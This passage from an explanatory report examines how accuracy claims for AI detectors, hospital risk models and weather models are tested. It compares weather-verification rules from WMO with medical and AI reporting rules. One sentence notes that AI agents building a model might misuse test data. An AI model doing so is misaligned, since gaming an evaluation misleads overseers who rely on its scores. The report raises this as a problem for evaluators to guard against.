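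Workado hadn't built or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, training it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% was their result on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary writing. The students' best published accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

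In its press release on the proposed settlement, the FTC gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is a mistake because, according to the complaint, 53.2% is a hit rate, which a detector could raise to 100% by flagging every text.

The complaint doesn't give the false alarm rate, but we can estimate it roughly if we assume that both figures come from the same test and that half of its texts were AI-written. The accuracy is then the average of the hit rate and the share of human texts correctly passed. That share would be 2 × 74.5% − 53.2%, or 95.8%, which leaves a false alarm rate of 4.2%. The detector's Peirce score would be 0.532 − 0.042, or 0.49, compared with 0 for a coin toss, so its flags would be informative even though it missed nearly half of the AI-written texts.

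The error doesn't make Workado's claim true, since the claim was false for its customers' texts on either figure. A weather verifier would have asked for the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, on the kind of text customers submit. The FTC's order, now final, bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its AI detectors without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence.

### False alarms when the event is rare

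Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. With a base rate *b*, a hit rate *H* and a false alarm rate *F*, the share of alarms that are false is:

(1 − *b*)*F* / ((1 − *b*)*F* + *bH*)

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays. The table compares the detector's tested performance, using the estimate above, with its advertised performance, assuming it is right 98.3% of the time on both human-written and AI-written essays.

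| AI-written essays | As tested: true and false alarms | Share false | As advertised: true and false alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 266 and 21 | 7% | 492 and 9 | 2% |
| 100 | 53 and 38 | 42% | 98 and 15 | 13% |
| 20 | 11 and 41 | 79% | 20 and 17 | 46% |

If students used AI for 20 of the 1,000 essays, about four in five accusations would be wrong at the detector's tested accuracy, and nearly half would be wrong even at its advertised accuracy. Finley's forecasts had the same problem because tornadoes are also rare. A test set that is half AI-written does not reveal this problem.

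### Hospital risk models in new hospitals

Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for medical records, also supplies hospitals with models that predict which patients are at risk. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 22 outside tests and compared them with the company's own figures:

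| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration claim held up in tests on about 543,000 patients, though the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across those tests. The claim about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, failed in all 11 tests, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range Epic claimed.

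The gap for end-of-life care is harder to interpret. Two of the three outside tests covered only cancer patients, who are more alike than the general population and therefore harder to rank. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUC of 0.82, much closer to Epic's figure. Comparing a claim with a new test is fair only if the patients in each vary to a similar degree, because a more varied group tends to produce a higher AUC, as pooling two islands does.

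Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, so this claim held up too. The AUC was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or tests that showed they suspected sepsis. This check is useful because an alarm adds little if the doctor is already treating the patient.

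With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, so most alarms were still false. That share depends as much on the base rate as on the AUC. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of visits, and 20% of flagged patients developed it. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but sepsis occurred in 6.4% of visits, and 26% of flagged patients developed it.

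The AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and most tests use only each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when evaluated once per stay, but an average AUC of 0.62 when evaluated every hour on whether its recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours.

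One reason for the difference is that the per-stay method selects scores based on the outcome. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours beforehand and discards earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score from the whole stay. Another reason may be that the researchers calculated AUC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Both sepsis and high scores were most common soon after arrival, and this shared timing raises the AUC when all hours are pooled. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 for the next four hours. But the hospitals in their study, unlike those in Boston, had tuned the model on their own patients.

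In the Boston data, sepsis developed in 3.3% of stays. The model caught 62% of those cases and flagged 12.4% of the other stays. In 1,000 stays, it would flag about 20 of the 33 patients who develop sepsis and 120 of the 967 who don't, or about six false alarms for each true one. Counted by the hour, there were 24 false alarms for each true one. The model's accuracy per stay was about 87%, compared with 96.7% for never raising an alarm. Its Peirce score was 0.50, almost the same as Finley's.

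A weather forecast verifier would have asked Epic for the base rate, the share of alarms that were true, and a score for each alert as nurses and doctors receive it, none of which a hospital can learn from an AUC.

### Why re-tested claims can't show how common inflation is

Researchers usually re-test claims that seem too good, that matter a great deal or that many people rely on, rather than a random sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 published claims are inflated, and researchers re-test half of those but only 5% of the 900 sound ones. They would re-test 50 inflated claims and 45 sound ones, so more than half of the re-tests would find inflation even though only 10% of all claims were inflated.

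Selection can also make the average in outside tests too high. Outsiders can't re-test a system whose owner refuses access, and owners with weak products have the most reason to refuse. Patel and colleagues point out that researchers may also be less likely to publish poor results. On the other hand, journal editors may find a failed claim more interesting than a confirmed one. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

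Their review is less selective than a single re-test because it covers every published outside test of one company's models that met its criteria. Epic's figures were clearly higher than the outside results for three of the five models with more than one study. That rate applies only to one company's most studied products. To estimate how often developers inflate accuracy claims, researchers would have to list the claims made in some field over a fixed period, draw a random sample and re-test every claim in it, including those nobody doubts.

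## What existing reporting rules require

Outside re-tests cover only the claims that someone chose to check. Weather forecasting centers avoid this selection by scoring every forecast on a fixed schedule and sharing the results. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets the rules.

### What WMO makes mandatory

The *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (WMO, 2023) requires each center that runs a global weather model to score its forecasts daily, at 24-hour steps up to ten days ahead. The manual prints mandatory practices in bold and recommended ones in ordinary type. Every month, each center sends its scores to a Lead Centre, which publishes all the centers' results in the same form. According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification*, WMO's congress gave ECMWF this role in 2011.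 ECMWF competes with the centers whose results it publishes, so it helps that they all use the same public formulas, which ECMWF lists in *Score definitions and requirements*.

For temperatures high in the atmosphere, centers must report mean error, root mean squared error and anomaly correlation. Anomaly correlation compares forecast and observed departures from climatology, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting that January will be colder than July. Centers only have to report the standard deviation of their forecast maps "if possible", although this would help show whether a model's maps are too smooth.

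WMO also fixes choices that could otherwise change a ranking. Centers score upper-air forecasts on the same grid, with points 1.5 degrees apart (about 170 km at the equator), and use the same climatology and list of weather-balloon stations. They must also score forecasts against their own analysis, meaning their own estimate of the weather at the time. This is a weakness because a center's analysis comes partly from its own model, so the analysis and the forecast can share errors, which then don't count against the forecast.

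For rain and wind at ground level, centers report the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct "no" forecasts at each weather station. WMO asks for counts instead of percentages so that readers can see the sample size. Anyone can calculate a different score from the same counts, as Finley's critics did.

The requirements differ by type of forecast:

| Forecast | Baseline | Uncertainty | Calibration | Test period |
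|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | Common climatology, used in the anomaly correlation | Lead Centre calculates it if it has daily scores | Average bias only | Every month |
| Ensemble | Common climatology, used in the recommended skill scores | No separate rule | Recommended | Every month |
| Seasonal forecast | Climatology, mandatory | Strongly recommended | Mandatory | Hindcasts covering at least 15 years |

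(For ensembles, the manual lists calibration data as recommended, but its detailed instructions say that centers "shall" calculate them. The CRPS is clearly mandatory.)

The Lead Centre calculates uncertainty with a bootstrap that draws blocks of three days instead of single days, because forecasts on consecutive days tend to have similar errors. Related questions in ForecastBench should be drawn in blocks for the same reason.

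WMO relies on centers to report their own failures to meet the mandatory rules. A center that falls short must tell WMO and say so on a website, and WMO's governing bodies then reconsider the center's official status.

Some rules are weak even when centers follow them. A 15-year hindcast contains only 15 winters, and Shi and colleagues found that 20 hindcasts are too few to judge a seasonal forecast.

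The tropical cyclone scores are subject to a version of the forecaster's dilemma. They measure how many real storms a model detected and how accurately it placed them, but they leave out forecast storms that never formed, so they don't penalize a model for producing too many cyclones. This is a practical concern, because *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECMWF's model already produced too many weak cyclones before a November 2024 upgrade made cyclones more frequent.

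### ECMWF's headline scores

Centers can add their own scores to WMO's minimum. ECMWF chose eight headline scores under its strategy for 2016–2025. The two primary scores measure lead time, which is how far ahead forecasts for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics stay above a set threshold. The thresholds are an anomaly correlation of 80% for pressure patterns about 5.5 km up and an ensemble CRPS skill of 25% for temperature about 1.5 km up. The other six scores cover rain, wind, tropical cyclones and surface temperature.

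One of the six counts how often the ensemble's CRPS for temperature five days ahead exceeds 5 degrees. This count isn't proper, even though the CRPS is. Suppose a forecaster believes that the temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 degrees. If the forecaster reports that belief, they can expect a CRPS above 5 degrees on 19% of days. Reporting a standard deviation of 10 degrees instead lowers the share to 16%, because a vaguer forecast is less often badly wrong. However, the average CRPS gets worse, rising from 3.4 to 3.7 degrees.

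ECMWF's 2024 upgrade reduced these large errors. It also widened the ensemble so much that some members gave "rather extreme scenarios", according to Haiden and colleagues, and ECMWF will probably narrow it again. Average CRPS for northern hemisphere winter temperatures also improved, by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead. The upgrade was therefore an improvement, but the count of large errors alone could not have established that.

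The same evaluation compares six-day forecasts with persistence. The forecasts' error fell to its lowest level yet in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, persistence also became slightly more accurate, so the weather there may have been easier to forecast. In the northern hemisphere, persistence became less accurate, which makes the improvement there better evidence of skill.

Routine scoring also makes it harder to publish only favorable results. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* highlights ECMWF's growing lead in upper-air forecasts. The full evaluation also shows that other centers have partly overtaken ECMWF in forecasting surface weather, especially at short range.

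### Scores used for training

Verification used to start after a forecast was made. AI developers now also use scores to train their models, so the choice of score affects the forecasts themselves. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes an October 2025 workshop where more than 200 experts discussed this problem. They noted that some scores lead to overly smooth forecasts and others to forecasts with too much rain. One aim of the workshop was to inform a revision of WMO's standard scores, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers* (2025).

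Once people aim for a high score, the score becomes a poorer guide to the quality they wanted to measure. This is often called Goodhart's law, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. The law covers two problems that need different remedies.

A model learns to do what its training score rewards. A model trained on squared error will smooth its forecasts, including those on new data, so a fresh test set scored the same way won't reveal the problem. Evaluators need to use a different score or check something that the training score ignores.

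The second is that developers adapt a model to particular test cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the model never trains on the test questions, because developers use repeated test results to choose settings. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on 500 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 83% on average. Versions of the same model usually make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, and testing the chosen version on new questions would remove it.

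*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends private test sets, regular new questions and disclosure of training cutoffs. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) warns that physics-based models will also face a growing risk of overfitting as evaluation has more influence on their development. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) proposes rules for testing forecasts meant for small farmers. It notes that researchers who let AI agents build a model may not know whether the agents misused the test data.

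Goodhart's law is a weaker objection to proper scores than to most other targets. If a system gets a better average Brier score than its rivals on forecasts of enough future events, its probabilities are better by that measure, whatever score its developers trained it on. The score can still leave out qualities that users care about, such as whether a weather map is physically possible.

### The WP-MIP comparison

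WMO's main response is the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project, or WP-MIP. It compares AI models, physics-based models and hybrids, in which an AI forecast steers the large-scale weather in a physics-based model. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and first results. By July 2026, 11 institutions had contributed forecasts to an archive of 31 terabytes.

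Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts, one starting every three days throughout 2024. The gap makes the forecasts more independent of one another. The organizers chose 2024 because many AI models were trained on data up to 2022, though some were fine-tuned on later data. They score every model against analyses from several centers, weighted equally, to reduce the advantage a model gets from being scored against its own center's analysis.

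Centers can submit one set of forecasts started from their own analysis and another started from ECMWF's. Comparing the two helps separate the quality of a model from the quality of its starting data. The Canadian and US AI models did better three to seven days ahead when they started from ECMWF's analysis. That may be because the analysis is more accurate, or because both models were trained on ECMWF data and learned its features. A German AI model trained on different data should help distinguish these explanations once its forecasts from ECMWF's analysis are available.

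The first results show why one score isn't enough:

| Model | Root mean squared error | Variation in the winds at day ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI model | Lowest of all beyond day seven | Too little, even in patterns about 8,000 km across |
| German AI model | Grows faster than in other AI models | Most realistic of the AI models |
| Hybrid models | 0.1–0.2 degrees higher than the AI models that steer them | Close to that of physics-based models |

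The errors are for temperature at an altitude of about 5.5 km. The Chinese model scored best by producing something like the average of many possible forecasts. Its developers had fine-tuned it to reduce errors up to ten days ahead, whereas the German developers trained theirs only on three-hour forecasts.

To measure variation, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues divided the energy of the forecast winds by the energy of the winds in ECMWF's analysis at each wavelength. They averaged this ratio over all the forecasts and took the square root, so a value of 1 means the forecasts varied as much as the analysis. Every AI model scored well below 1 at wavelengths under about 2,000 km.

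This check doesn't measure where the variation occurs, so a model could pass by adding random noise of the right strength, much like the small-scale noise that researchers found in GenCast's winds. A developer could also train a model to pass it. Squared error would penalize the noise and the energy ratio would penalize the smoothing, so the two measures are harder to exploit together than separately.

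Other checks look for forecasts of impossible weather. The simplest example is negative rainfall, which one version of ECMWF's AI model has produced. In *What is a realistic forecast?*, Ben-Bouallègue (2026) describes this kind of check as a move from verification to falsification. WP-MIP's organizers also plan to have working forecasters judge rain maps without knowing which model made them. *Verification for AI- and physics-based weather prediction* describes another WMO project, which aims to connect neighborhood methods and proper scores, two approaches that have largely developed separately.

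WP-MIP includes no ensembles, and the one year it covers contains few extreme events. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) addresses the shortage of extreme events with tests built around high-impact weather, scored against observations where possible. All contributions to WP-MIP so far come from weather services and public research centers, so the archive can't show how the technology companies' models compare. As of June 2026, WMO's *Ver-AI Workshop on Verification of AI-Based Meteorological Forecasts* still described the in-depth assessment of AI forecasts as "very incomplete".

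The test year will also go out of date once developers train on 2024 data, and the organizers haven't yet designed a replacement. A live contest avoids this problem. In the AI Weather Quest, described by ECMWF (2026), 42 teams have submitted forecasts every week for the weeks ahead and received scores once the weather was known. But each competition period lasts only 13 weeks, so luck strongly influences who wins.

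### Rules for medicine and for AI in general

The best-known reporting rules for prediction models outside weather come from medicine. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in *The BMJ* in 2024, covers papers on clinical prediction models. Under it, authors should report calibration as well as discrimination (usually as an AUC), and give confidence intervals. A hospital needs both calibration and discrimination because a model can rank patients well and still give risk estimates that are twice as high as they should be.

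Publishing a good checklist does not ensure that authors follow it. In 2022, Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked 152 papers on machine-learning models in medicine against the original TRIPOD checklist, and the median paper reported only 39% of the applicable items. Those papers came out before TRIPOD+AI, so reporting may be better now.

Government rules on AI are less specific about scores. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. It calls for performance tests with measures of uncertainty and comparisons with benchmarks, but doesn't prescribe particular scores. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, but doesn't name a metric or a baseline. A provider could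 therefore declare a high accuracy for a rare-event detector without telling the buyer how accurate a detector that never raised an alarm would be.

WMO's rules are much more precise because they apply to a small group of centers that do similar work and want official status. WMO can reconsider a center's status, but that gives it no power over an AI company that never applied.

### Whether weather methods transfer to AI

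The main objection to using these methods for AI is that weather is unusually easy to verify. Outcomes arrive every day, forecasters largely agree on the observations, and the known climate provides a reference forecast. AI tests often have few cases, disputed answers and no obvious reference forecast. Each of these points is partly right.

Weather forecasters have fewer independent cases than it seems, because nearby days and places have similar weather. A year of WP-MIP provides only 122 forecasts per model, while many AI benchmarks have thousands of questions. The shortage is most serious for live forecasting questions and rare events. Tveter (2022), in *Verification Handbook*, a guide from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, gives the example of a model that beats another in 7 out of 10 cases. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the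 time. The first model would have to keep winning 70% of cases for about 57 independent cases before its lead reached three standard deviations. (The handbook prints 130, but that doesn't follow from the standard deviation it uses.)

Checking calibration takes more data. If events that a system gives an 80% probability happen only 70% of the time, an evaluator needs about 140 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. Checking ten groups of probabilities this closely would take well over a thousand forecasts, which is feasible for a question-answering benchmark but not for a study of 87 mathematical conjectures.

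Disputed answers are a problem in weather too, as the disagreement over which heat records fell in 2022 shows. JWGFVR says that evaluators can ignore errors in the observations if they are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. The same test works for AI benchmarks. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score only 97%. That hardly matters when comparing systems that score 50% and 60%, but it matters a lot when comparing 96% with 97%, because most of the remaining "errors" may be in the key. In that case, evaluators should check the disputed answers before comparing the systems.

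The lack of a natural reference is the most serious difficulty. The base rate on a benchmark depends on which questions its creators chose to write, whereas London's climate is the same whether or not anyone tests a forecast there. Evaluators can still compare a system with the most common answer, a model that lacks the relevant input, a market price or the previous system. None of these is as neutral as climatology, and developers could choose whichever makes their system look best. The WMO solved this problem by supplying one climatology to every center, and benchmark organizers could publish a single reference score for the same purpose. A new kind of task, such as proving open conjectures, may have no good reference.

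AI systems also change quickly, so test results may apply to a version that nobody uses any more. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* proposes that forecasters disclose any changes since the test and any differences between hindcasts and live forecasts, and explain how they expect these to affect performance. This would work for AI products too, but it relies on developers to predict the effect. *Why machines will still not rule the world* makes the stronger argument that a fixed benchmark can't show how a system will perform when conditions change. That is right, and applies equally to weather models in a changing climate. Regular testing reduces the problem by revealing a decline soon after it starts.

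The table summarizes what each method would require from someone testing an AI system:

| Practice | Data needed | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill score | The reference forecast's score on the same cases | Usually very little computing | New tasks with no sensible reference |
| Calibration curve | Stated probabilities, with about 140 forecasts in a group to detect a 10-point error | Collecting probabilities as well as answers | Small tests and very rare events |
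| Confidence interval | A score for each case, and a record of which cases are related | Minutes of computing | Tests in which one event decides most of the outcomes |
| Neighborhood scoring | Outcomes with a meaningful distance between them | Agreeing on a window in advance | Names, categories and most multiple-choice questions |
| Live testing | A steady supply of new outcomes | Weeks or years of waiting | Questions about the distant future |
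| Private or regularly replaced questions | New questions with reliable answers | Expert time to write and check them | Comparisons between editions of different difficulty |
| Consistency checks | Known limits on what is possible | Expert time to identify the limits | Forecasts that are possible but wrong |

Consistency checks are the only practice in the table that needs no outcomes, so an evaluator can find errors on the day of the forecast. A language model that gave each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election would be making an error equivalent to forecasting negative rainfall.

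Keeping benchmark questions private prevents developers from training on them, but it conflicts with the recommendation in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* to give more weight to results that others can check because the data and code are public. Weather services can publish everything because new weather keeps providing new test cases. Benchmark organizers could do something similar by keeping each set of questions private while it is in use and publishing it, along with the models' answers, when they replace it.
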